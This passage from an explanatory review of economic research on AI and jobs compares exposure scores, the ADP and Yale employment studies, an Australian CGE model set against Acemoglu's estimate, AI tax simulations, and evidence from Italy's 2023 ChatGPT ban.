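**Timing.** A more serious problem is that exposed occupations were already doing worse before AI could have had much effect. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that their unemployment risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released in November. This finding relies on unemployment claims that record only broad groups of occupations. The groups' average exposure ranges from 0.07 in construction to 0.74 in computing and mathematics. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) scores tasks by whether a worker produces a first version of something or judges whether it is correct. White-collar occupations with more of the first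 kind of work have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, and this pattern did not change after 2022.

A score can predict weak employment for reasons unrelated to AI. Jobs with high scores are often office jobs that require a degree, and the pandemic, remote work and higher interest rates affected those jobs differently from other jobs.

### Why two well-known studies seem to disagree

People debating AI's effect on jobs in the United States often contrast two pieces of research. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports a large fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations. The first in a series of reports from the Budget Lab at Yale, published in October 2025, found a stable labour market.

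Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, a payroll company. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five equal groups using Eloundou's β. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (89% of its starting level instead of 110%).

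The paper finds no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring, since separations fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. It is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

In their first report, the Yale researchers instead measured how the mix of occupations across the whole labour market had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, as they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations at greatest risk, but they found no such decline.

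The difference in age groups accounts for much of the apparent conflict. In the ADP data, workers aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the total, and 57% of them started out in the two most exposed groups, so young workers in exposed jobs were less than 5.7% of everyone employed. A 21-point shortfall in their employment equals at most 1.2% of all jobs. Because that shortfall is spread over many occupations and three and a half years, it would barely change a measure of the whole occupational mix.

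Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

**Where the data come from.** The Yale series uses the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. It represents the whole country, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find it too small to give reliable figures for young workers in particular occupations. ADP's payroll data are far more detailed, but the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs, and following a fixed set of firms excludes any that opened or closed.

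To see how much this matters, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their sample with the American Community Survey, a larger government survey. The table shows young workers' employment growth between 2022 and 2024 in the most exposed group minus that in the least exposed group, in percentage points.

| Sector | ADP | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
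| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources show similar results for office-based services but very different ones for education, health and government. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. Without the weights, the overall gap in the government survey is −4.7 points, still much smaller than in the ADP data. The 19% figure is therefore reasonable evidence about ADP's clients but a poor estimate for the whole country.

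The following estimates show how far employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed group had fallen behind the least exposed by June 2026, after allowing for other features of each occupation. They are based on ADP clients with records going back to 2018.

| Allowing for | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
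| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically significant. It is unclear which estimate is better. If graduates had trouble finding work for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. But AI may be particularly good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

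The gap's history is ambiguous too. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by 30. By late 2022, the fall had only reversed the pandemic boom. The remaining 17 points are harder to explain as a return to normal. The decline was also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most, although those states may differ in other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early indicators and say the results do not measure AI's causal effect.

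### What a score leaves out

Several things have to happen before exposure changes anyone's job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys from 2024 and 2025 in which nearly half of US workers used AI. More recent data suggest slow growth on some measures. Revelio Labs reports that 7.2% of workers had an AI skill in September 2026, up from 7.1% in July, and that the number of firms adopting AI for the first time each month fell by 17%. But many people use AI without having a skill that such data would record, and the total number of firms that have adopted AI still rises when there are fewer new adopters each month.

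Some firms have adopted AI much more extensively. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Two occupations with the same score can therefore be at very different stages of AI adoption, depending on where people work.

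AI may be able to do a task but cost more than a person. According to Anthropic's study of robots, robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with workers on only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Software is usually much cheaper to copy than a robot is to build, so the gap between what AI can do and what it can do at a competitive price should be smaller for LLMs.

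**Demand.** Even where firms adopt AI, the effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose a firm's 100 workers divide their time equally among ten tasks, and AI halves the time needed for three of the tasks. Each unit of output then needs 15% less labour. If wages are the firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, its price also falls by 15%. The table shows how many workers the firm would then need, assuming a constant elasticity of demand.

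| Elasticity of demand | Change in output | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85 |
| −0.5 | +8% | 92 |
| −1 | +18% | 100 |
| −2 | +38% | 118 |

The occupation's α score is 0.3 in every row, but the change in employment ranges from a loss of 15 jobs to a gain of 18. Real changes in demand are easier to observe in markets where customers buy one task at a time, such as online freelancing.

**New tasks.** O\*NET lists the work people do now, so it can miss work that AI creates, such as checking AI output. At Anthropic, even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents write, so they build tools to monitor the agents instead. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", and it would not have appeared in a list of tasks from 2023.

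**Which tasks remain.** Automating the simple parts of a job can make the worker more valuable, while automating the difficult parts can let less skilled people do the job for lower pay. Lund and colleagues cite a study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026), in which only automation that lowered the expertise a job required predicted stagnating wages and job losses. An ordinary exposure score does not distinguish between the two kinds of automation.

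Under the rubric from Eloundou and colleagues, raters judge whether AI would save time on a task, so a task can qualify even if the law forbids leaving it to a machine. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that raters had difficulty with tasks where a rule or custom requires human judgement, such as counselling.

This omission matters most for assessing AI policy. California's automated-decision rules, for example, apply to hiring software used without meaningful human involvement. An employer might respond by having a recruiter review each application. That would change the recruiter's work but not the recruiter's exposure score, because the tasks and the software's abilities would be the same.

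### Using a score to target retraining

An exposure score gives the share of a job's tasks that AI would let a worker do in half the time. Suppose a country has 200,000 office clerks with a score of 0.5 (the figures are invented). If all of a clerk's tasks took equally long to begin with, halving the time for half of them would save a quarter of the working day. A labour ministry deciding whom to retrain could not conclude from the score that AI will eliminate 100,000 clerical jobs. Employers might cut jobs or give clerks more to do, depending on factors the score doesn't measure.

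The ministry could still use scores to decide which occupations to examine first. It should start with those that several scores rank highly and avoid relying on a precise cut-off. US officials can also consult the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

Next, the ministry should ask which of these workers would struggle to find another job. Manning and colleagues (2026), whose work Lund and colleagues describe, combine exposure with savings, transferable skills, age and the ability to move to another area. They find that highly exposed workers tend to be relatively well placed to adapt. Ranking people by exposure alone would therefore send much of the money to those who need it least. Including the other factors helps the ministry find the smaller groups and regions with high exposure and few resources.

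The ministry also needs to know what is happening to these workers. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job loss in the state. A tracker like this can show whether predicted job losses are happening, but it will miss people who cannot claim because they have never had a job.

That gap matters because much of the evidence points to reduced hiring. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less recruitment. Retraining current clerks would do little for a 22-year-old who cannot get hired. If hiring is the main problem, the ministry might do better to spend part of its budget on apprenticeships or help with finding a first job, and compare the results with those of retraining.

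## Generative AI in a model of the Australian economy

*Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (Lennox and Dixon, 2026) adds AI exposure scores to a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model of Australia to estimate how many workers each occupation will need once AI does part of the work. California used the same kind of whole-economy model for its automated-decision rules. In the paper's main simulation, generative AI raises Australia's GDP by 29.8% over roughly two decades. For the United States, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. The two estimates differ mainly in how many tasks firms are expected to use AI for.

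### How the model assigns tasks

The model has 45 industries and 97 occupations. Each occupation consists of many small tasks. Firms have each task done in the cheapest way, whether by a worker alone, by a worker using AI, or automatically by equipment running AI.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an hour of an office worker's time costs $50. Giving the worker AI raises the cost to $55, while automating an hour of work costs $45 in equipment and AI services. The firm divides the cost of each method by its productivity relative to a worker alone.

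| Task | Productivity of worker with AI | Productivity of automation | Cost, worker alone | Cost, worker with AI | Cost, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter | 1.5 | 1.1 | $50 | $37 | $41 |
| Sorting invoices | 1.2 | 1.5 | $50 | $46 | $30 |
| Calming an angry customer | 1.0 | 0.6 | $50 | $55 | $75 |

The worker drafts the letter with AI, a machine sorts the invoices, and the worker deals with the customer alone.

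Nobody has measured these productivities for every task in an economy, so Lennox and Dixon treat them as random draws from a Fréchet distribution. Most draws from this distribution are moderate and a few are very large. The share of tasks in which productivity exceeds a level *x* is

1 − exp(−(*κ* ÷ *x*)ᵅ)

The scale *κ* moves all the draws up or down. A smaller shape parameter *α* makes very large gains more common (a "fatter tail"). The draws for the two ways of using AI are correlated, because tasks that suit a worker with AI often suit automation too.

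The exposure scores determine *κ*. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, publishes two scores for each occupation, one for tasks in which AI could help a worker and one for tasks it could automate. Across the workforce, these average 0.638 and 0.383. Lennox and Dixon's *Generative AI and Occupational Change in Australia* (2026), a shorter paper on the same model, explains most clearly how the scores determine *κ*. They choose *κ* so that, if AI services were free and the other AI method did not exist, the share of tasks worth doing with AI would equal the score. With *α* at their main value of 5, a score of 0.638 requires a *κ* of 1.003.

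In an occupation with average scores, automation could be cheaper than a worker without AI for 38% of tasks. But a worker with AI is cheaper still for many of those tasks, so automation is the cheapest option for only about 9% if AI services are free and other prices stay the same. In the full simulation, where AI services cost money and prices adjust, workers use AI for 46.7% of tasks, 9.1% are automated, and workers do the remaining 44.2% without AI.

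### What makes up the 29.8%

The baseline is a projection of the Australian economy to 2050 without generative AI. Lennox and Dixon compare it with an economy that has fully adopted the technology, and assume that AI use abroad also raises demand for Australian exports by 10%. The workforce is the same size in both.

| Source of the gain | Contribution to GDP (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Higher productivity in tasks done with AI | 10.1 |
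| More buildings, vehicles and similar capital | 12.3 |
| More equipment for newly automated tasks | 6.1 |
| More equipment for tasks that were already automated | 1.2 |

Only a third of the gain comes directly from AI making tasks cheaper. The rest comes from investment. In the model, investors require a fixed rate of return, so when AI makes capital more useful, firms add more of it until the return falls back to that rate.

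This capital requires investment to rise from 34.5% to 40.7% of GDP, so household consumption grows by only 16.2%. Consumption growth is the better measure of how much Australians gain, but it compares two end points and leaves out what households give up while the country builds the extra capital. The 16.2% figure also assumes that Australians save enough to own their usual share of the capital. If foreign investors paid for more of it, more of the income would go abroad. Within Australia, labour's share of income falls from 60.0% to 52.4%.

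### Which occupations gain and lose

The table shows the change in employment in thousands, out of a workforce of 17.3 million.

| Occupational group | Change |
|---|---|
| Technicians and trades workers | +124 |
| Machinery operators and drivers | +75 |
| Labourers | +52 |
| Managers | +42 |
| Community and personal service workers | −4 |
| Sales workers | −23 |
| Professionals | −78 |
| Clerical and administrative workers | −187 |

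General clerks lose the most jobs (62,000), and engineers gain the most (47,000), followed by electricians (35,000). Demand for machinery, mining and construction drives many of the gains. Output of machinery and equipment more than doubles, although this depends on assuming that automating office work takes much the same kind of equipment as firms buy today. Health care is highly exposed to AI but grows by only about 15%, because demand for it rises slowly.

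The simulated changes in employment range from a 22% fall in some office occupations to a 13% rise in some manual ones. Lennox and Dixon call this moderate compared with the decade to 2024, when employment fell by more than 15% in seven occupations. The contrast is stronger than it looks, because the Australian workforce grew by 25% in that decade but stays constant in the model. An occupation that shrank by 2.5% in those years lost 22% of its share of the workforce, as much as the occupation with the largest fall in the simulation.

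Much more work changes within occupations than moves between them. People working without AI stop doing work equivalent to about 11 million full jobs, but most of that work stays in the same occupations and is done with AI instead.

The model assumes that everyone has a job, so job gains and losses must add up to zero and it cannot show unemployment. It also includes no new occupations. A government could use the results to see which training places it may need in 2045, but not how many clerks will be out of work before then.

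### Why the shape of the distribution matters so much

Both of Lennox and Dixon's papers give the same main results, but the shorter one varies only the growth in export demand, which gives GDP gains between 27.4% and 32.6%. The longer one runs nine further simulations with other assumptions, and the gain ranges from 18.3% to 45.9%.

The GDP gain is most sensitive to the shape *α*, and more than doubles when *α* falls from 7 to 3. An exposure score gives the share of tasks in which AI helps, but not how much it helps. The next table applies the Fréchet formula to a score of 0.638, again with free AI services.

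| Shape *α* | Tasks in which AI raises productivity | By at least half | To at least double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (thin tail) | 64% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 5 (main case) | 64% | 13% | 3% |
| 3 (fat tail) | 64% | 26% | 12% |

In the full model, the total share of tasks done with AI rises only from 49% to 60% as *α* falls from 7 to 3, so most of the extra GDP must come from larger gains per task. In experiments on coding and writing, AI reduced the time taken by 26–40%, equivalent to raising productivity by 35–67%, but a few experiments on suitable tasks are weak evidence about the distribution of gains across all tasks. Lennox and Dixon acknowledge that the evidence for their choice of *α* is limited.

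The more familiar economic assumptions affect the GDP gain less. Changing how easily firms can substitute one task for another, or capital for tasks, alters it by 2.6 percentage points.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much smaller

Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, relied on Hulten's theorem. According to this result, when one part of an economy becomes cheaper to run, total productivity rises by the saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP. For AI, the calculation is:

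share of tasks done with AI × saving in labour cost × labour's share of costs

4.6% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66%

Acemoglu calculated the 4.6% by multiplying two shares. He used the scores by Eloundou and colleagues to classify about 20% of work as exposed to AI, then assumed that firms would find AI worthwhile for 23% of that work within ten years. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, not language models. The 27% is the average saving in two experiments, one with writers and one with customer service agents.

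The same formula gives the average saving implied by the Australian results. Workers and machines use AI for 55.8% of tasks, and labour receives 60% of income, so a direct gain of 10.1% requires an average saving of about 30%.

| | Acemoglu's estimate | Australian model |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 10 years | About 20 years |
| Tasks done with AI | 4.6% | 55.8% |
| Saving in labour cost per task | 27% | About 30% |
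| Direct productivity gain | 0.66% | 10.1% |
| Rise in GDP, including extra investment | About 1% | 29.8% |

The direct gain is 15 times as large in the Australian model as in the other estimate, and the difference in the share of tasks accounts for a factor of 12. The savings from AI when firms use it are nearly the same in both estimates.

Neither share is a good forecast. Lennox and Dixon assume that firms use AI wherever it is cheaper, with no legal or organisational obstacles, so their 55.8% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Acemoglu's 4.6% now looks too low. It is based on ratings of what language models could do in 2023, and by early 2026 people were already using Claude for 33% of computer and mathematical work, though that is one of the most exposed fields. Aghion and Bunel (2024), whom Lennox and Dixon cite, applied Hulten's theorem with more optimistic inputs than Acemoglu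 and got about 0.68% a year, ten times his figure.

### When faster tasks do not mean more output

Both calculations start from savings on individual tasks, which may not reach the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

A gap of that size can arise when only part of the work gets faster. Suppose coding is 36% of the work behind a release, and design, testing and review make up the rest. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes 0.36 ÷ 2.8 + 0.64 = 0.77 of the original time, so the team can publish 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could publish only 56% more.

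The Australian model allows for some of this, because its tasks are poor substitutes for one another and a firm cannot replace testing with more code. But it takes the list of tasks as given. If AI-written code needs more review than human code, the exposure scores leave out the extra work. More releases also do not necessarily mean more value, because GDP measures what customers pay, and a new version of an unwanted app adds little to it.

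### How a tax or a restriction would enter the model

Lennox and Dixon do not simulate any rule. They mention regulation of working practices, professional duties and privacy law as reasons why actual use of AI could stay below their estimate. Still, their equations show where a policy would enter the model. A tax on AI services would raise the cost of both AI methods. A law that requires a person to carry out certain tasks would rule out automating them.

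Take an occupation with average exposure scores, and suppose AI services add 10% to the cost of a task under either method. With wages and other prices held constant, the formulas give these shares of tasks:

| Policy | Worker alone | Worker with AI | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| 20% tax on AI services | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Ban on full automation | 53% | 47% | 0% |

Under the ban, most of the formerly automated tasks go to workers who use AI, because tasks that suit automation also tend to suit workers using AI. An estimate that assigned all of these tasks to workers without AI would overstate the cost of the ban. The full model would then calculate the effects on wages, investment and trade. It would not include any harm that the ban prevents.

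The fixed cost of documenting an AI system is harder to include, because every cost in the model rises with the amount of work.

A rule restricting AI costs only the part of the 29.8% gain that it removes or delays. Estimating that part requires evidence on how firms would respond, which the model does not provide.

*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, simulates a tax on income from AI capital, after depreciation, in the United States, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone. The tax raises the most revenue at a rate of about 92%. At that rate, the stock of AI capital falls by 63% and output by 1.8%. The payment to each person rises only from 2.9% to 3.4% of an average worker's income, because AI is still a small part of all capital.

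They also combine the tax with a halving of AI prices and find that this leaves low-skill workers, and the population on average, better off than today. AI prices might fall without the tax, so the last column of the table compares the combination with cheaper AI alone. Welfare is expressed as an equivalent permanent change in consumption, and all figures are percentages.

| | Cheaper AI | Cheaper AI and the tax | Effect of the tax |
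|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +1.00 | −0.85 | −1.85 |
| Welfare of low-skill workers | +0.22 | +1.05 | +0.83 |
| Welfare of high-skill workers | +1.46 | −0.42 | −1.88 |
| Welfare of business owners | −0.20 | −0.71 | −0.51 |
| Average welfare | +0.62 | +0.40 | −0.22 |

Measured against the right baseline, the tax still helps low-skill workers but lowers average welfare. A government might want it for its effect on inequality.

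The paper's most ambitious policy is a basic income of $12,000 a year. It requires an 84% tax on AI capital income and a consumption tax of 28%, up from 6.4%. Output ends up 5.2% lower than today, even with cheaper AI.

In Luduvice and Pinheiro's model, halving AI prices raises output by only 1%, far less than the Australian result. They estimated the role of AI from data on computer hardware up to 2024, when AI capital was still small, while Lennox and Dixon used scores that rate what the technology could eventually do. The same tax would probably have much larger effects in the Australian model.

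**Limits on computing power.** Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model of how investment in computing leads to automation and growth, which anyone can run online. Users can simulate subsidies or taxes on AI research, a cap on the size of large training runs, or a tax on hardware. They could use the cap to estimate how many years a limit on training would delay automation.

*GATE* is much less suited to judging whether the limit is worthwhile. In the model, a single planner chooses investment to maximise people's consumption over time, and there is no term for accidents or misuse. In the basic version the planner makes the best choice, so a cap can only make the result worse. An optional setting lets the planner invest too little in research, in which case a subsidy can help. The model also has no wages or prices, so it cannot be used to work out who pays for a policy.

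None of these papers assesses a specific law. California used a CGE model to assess its automated-decision rules, but it entered the rules as a cost to business, and the model included no tasks that AI could take over.

### The best tax depends on competition between AI companies

The models so far assume that AI companies have no power over prices. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, examine what changes if one company controls the supply of AI. In their model of taxes, some workers do tasks that AI can also do, and others have the skills to build AI. When the price of AI falls, the wages of replaceable workers fall too, because employers can choose either. The wages of AI builders rise as AI becomes more productive.

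In one of their examples, both groups are equally large and earn 50 when firms begin to use AI. The next table follows from their equations for competitive supply. Its last two columns show the tax on AI builders' wages that would pay for each of two goals.

| Productivity of AI | Wage of replaceable workers | Wage of AI builders | Tax to keep replaceable workers at 50 | Tax to give both groups equal pay |
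|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 35 | 71 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 17 | 150 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 13 | 200 | 19% | 47% |

As AI improves, the tax needed to protect replaceable workers from losses peaks and then falls, because AI builders' pay eventually grows faster than the compensation they have to fund. The tax needed to equalize pay keeps rising. A government therefore has to choose its goal before it can decide whether to raise or lower taxes.

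A monopolist charges more for AI, so firms adopt less of it. Replaceable workers lose less before tax, but the economy also produces less. At first, the monopolist's profit is too small to compensate the workers, even if the government taxes it. In the same example, the profit becomes large enough only when AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when firms began to use it. Until then, the government must also tax AI builders to compensate the workers. Capping the price of AI at the competitive level would restore the lost output, and with suitable transfers all workers would be better off than under the monopoly.

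The result depends on the strong assumption that everyone works the same amount whatever the tax, but a country that taxed AI engineers at 25% more than their neighbours might lose some of them. Jackson and Kanik also chose their numbers for illustration, so the 5.9 is not a forecast for any country.

### How earlier CGE forecasts turned out

Checking the Australian forecast will take decades, but economists have used CGE models for trade agreements long enough to compare predictions with outcomes. Kehoe (2005), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models of the Impact of NAFTA*, examined three leading models of the 1994 trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. The models greatly underestimated the growth of trade between the three countries and were poor at predicting which industries the agreement would affect most.

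One reason was that much of the growth came from products the countries had barely traded before. Such models scale existing trade up or down, so a product with almost no trade at the start has almost none at the end. The Australian model has a similar limitation, since it starts from today's tasks and occupations and cannot add new ones.

The comparison is partly unfair because the models predicted only the effect of the agreement, while actual trade also reflected everything else that happened in the 1990s, including Mexico's currency crisis. Kehoe reports that a model of Spain's entry into the European Community did well once the modellers added other events of the period, such as the fall in oil prices. Adding events afterwards helps to show whether a model works, but a government deciding in advance does not know which events to add.

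Later research is divided. Shikher (2012), in *Predicting the Effects of NAFTA*, used a newer kind of trade model with data from before the agreement and predicted the changes in trade much better. Kehoe, Pujolàs and Rossbach (2017), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, still found the standard models weak for individual industries and recommended more detailed data on products. Peter Dixon and Rimmer, of the research centre that later produced the Australian AI model, tested forecasts for about 500 American industries in *Validating a Detailed, Dynamic CGE Model of the USA* (2010). The errors were large, but smaller than those from extending past trends.

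Shikher's model, like Lennox and Dixon's, uses a Fréchet distribution to represent differences in productivity. For trade, economists can estimate the shape of that distribution from long records of prices and trade flows. No comparable records exist yet for AI, so the shape parameter, which influences the Australian GDP estimate more than any other number, is still an assumption.

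## What Italy's ChatGPT ban revealed

For four weeks in spring 2023, people in Italy could use ChatGPT only by hiding their location. The economy-wide models described above rely on assumptions about how much firms gain from AI, but Italy's ban let researchers observe what happened when people suddenly lost access to it. Two teams studied software developers and reached opposite conclusions about how the ban affected less experienced ones. A third team found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI fell about 9% behind those of similar firms elsewhere in Europe. Four weeks without ChatGPT can hardly explain such a large gap.

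### The order and the block

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT leaked some users' conversations and payment details, according to the news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Liguori and Foco's *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (2023) summarises the decision, which rested on the GDPR. The authority's president issued the order alone as a matter of urgency, and the authority ratified it on 8 April, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

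The order applied to OpenAI and did not forbid anyone to use ChatGPT. OpenAI responded on 31 March by blocking internet addresses in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

Firms that choose to adopt AI often differ from other firms, for example in management quality, so simply comparing the two groups can mislead. The block cut off all Italian users on the same day, whatever their skill. The authority acted over privacy rather than economic conditions, and the press had not predicted the ban. Neighbouring countries kept their access, so researchers could use difference-in-differences. They could also check whether any effect disappeared when access returned. Gu and Spann (2025) use the same event in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* to study how many reviews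 consumers write.

The design's weakness is that it relies on only one event in one country. Anything else that affected Italy differently that month, such as work patterns in the days before Easter, can be mistaken for an effect of the ban.

### Developers produced less, or more

The earliest estimate came from Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023). In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, they reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France.

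The 50% fall was in releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, 2.4% published a release on an average day, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. About 964 of the Italian users were in this group, so the effect over two days was roughly 23 fewer releases, counting at most one per person per day. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to a fall of about 90%. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did releases over the next three working days.

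A year later, the same researchers replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed 36,358 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it began, and measured whether each user produced anything on a given day, such as new code or a release. They found no significant effect on Italian users as a whole. Users whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, whom they class as less experienced, became about 8% more likely to produce something. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Experienced users closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks.

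Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing people who could not easily spot them. This is possible, but two of their checks weaken the evidence. Their main estimate allows Italy and the comparison countries to follow different trends over the eight days. Without that allowance, the ban appears to raise output among all Italian users by a statistically significant 5%. Acceptance of changes by less experienced users had also dipped in Italy in the week before the ban, by about half as much as it later rose, so part of the rise may be a return to normal.

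Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban using the same website in *Beyond Code*, but found the opposite. They collected data on 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after. They matched Italian users with similar users abroad and counted new projects, code updates and proposed changes. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Output fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of accounts, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

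| Study | Users | Compared with | Change in Italy during the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 | Austria, France | Releases down about 50% for two days, among users with an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | 36,358 | Austria, France, Spain | Chance of any output up 3% (not significant); newer accounts up 8% |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Amount of output down 6.4%; newest accounts down 15.2% |

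Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show the effect of losing ChatGPT. That cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies, because the team's own weekly estimates show a 7.9% fall in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The two teams also chose different comparison countries, baselines and measures of output. Applying both methods to the same users would show which of these choices matters.

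The 6.4% figure depends on the baseline. Italian output was already falling slightly relative to the other countries in February and March, although no earlier week differed significantly from the last week before the ban. The weekly estimates imply a fall of about 4% if the baseline is only the last four weeks before the ban. The recovery after 28 April is better evidence that the ban had some effect, since a continuing decline would not have reversed on that date.

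Bonabi and colleagues also credit ChatGPT with raising "knowledge sharing", such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%, but this result is less convincing. The ban did not significantly reduce knowledge sharing. The 9.6% compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and developers had access to ChatGPT in both periods.

### Why a 9% gap in share prices is hard to interpret

A firm's share price reflects the profits investors expect it to earn, so it can respond to a rule long before any change appears in the firm's accounts. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms from the rest of the EU and the UK by industry, size and profitability.

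Bertomeu and colleagues measured exposure with industry scores from *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023). These scores combine ratings of how much ChatGPT could help with each occupation's tasks. The exposed group included information companies and firms in professional, scientific and technical services. Bertomeu and colleagues left out banks and insurers because a banking crisis was disturbing their share prices at the time.

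During the ban, exposed Italian firms returned about 4.0% less than other Italian firms, after allowing for features such as size and recent returns. In the matched sample from other countries, exposed firms returned 4.7% more than the rest. The estimated effect is the difference between the two:

−4.0% − 4.7% = −8.7%

More than half of the estimate therefore comes from exposed firms doing well abroad. The estimate measures the ban's effect only if exposed Italian firms would have done as well as those firms without the ban. Other ways of measuring exposure, such as how often managers mentioned AI to investors, gave similar results. Small and newly founded firms also lagged by about 7%, which Bertomeu and colleagues take as a sign that ChatGPT had been helping them compete with larger rivals.

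The gap is a problem because it is much larger than profits lost during the ban could explain. Suppose a firm earns the same profit every year and investors discount future profits at 8%. The firm is then worth 12.5 years of profit, and one month's profit is 0.7% of its value. Even a firm that earned nothing during the ban should have lost less than 1% of its value. To justify a loss of 8.7%, investors would have to expect no profit for about 13 months, or profits 8.7% lower forever.

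If the ban caused the gap, investors must have taken it as a sign of lasting restrictions in Italy. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why exposed shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. But the shares would also have failed to recover if something else had caused the fall.

The timing is also consistent with other causes. A simple comparison of exposed and other Italian shares shows a gap of 1.5% after three days and 5.5% by the end of the ban, so most of the gap appeared well after the news was public. The estimates also give large firms more weight, and the information industry includes telecoms and media companies, so bad news at one big telecoms company could have widened the gap.

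Bertomeu and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that exposed firms react more strongly to bad news about Italy. When the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022, exposed firms did not fall behind. The researchers also got similar results using only UK firms for comparison, which matters because France, Spain and Germany opened their own investigations of ChatGPT in April. Neither test rules out news about particular companies as an explanation.

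A gap between two groups of firms also doesn't show the cost to the country, because it could open when exposed firms lose value or when their competitors gain it. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the total value of the Italian stock market. Yet Olin Business School, part of one researcher's university, said in the title of its press release *A cautionary tale* (2023) that the ban "hurt businesses, economy".

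The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts, and its abstract does not mention the 9%. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian firms, and their forecasts became less accurate. This comparison is more convincing because news about a firm reaches both groups.

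### From the ban to the cost of a future restriction

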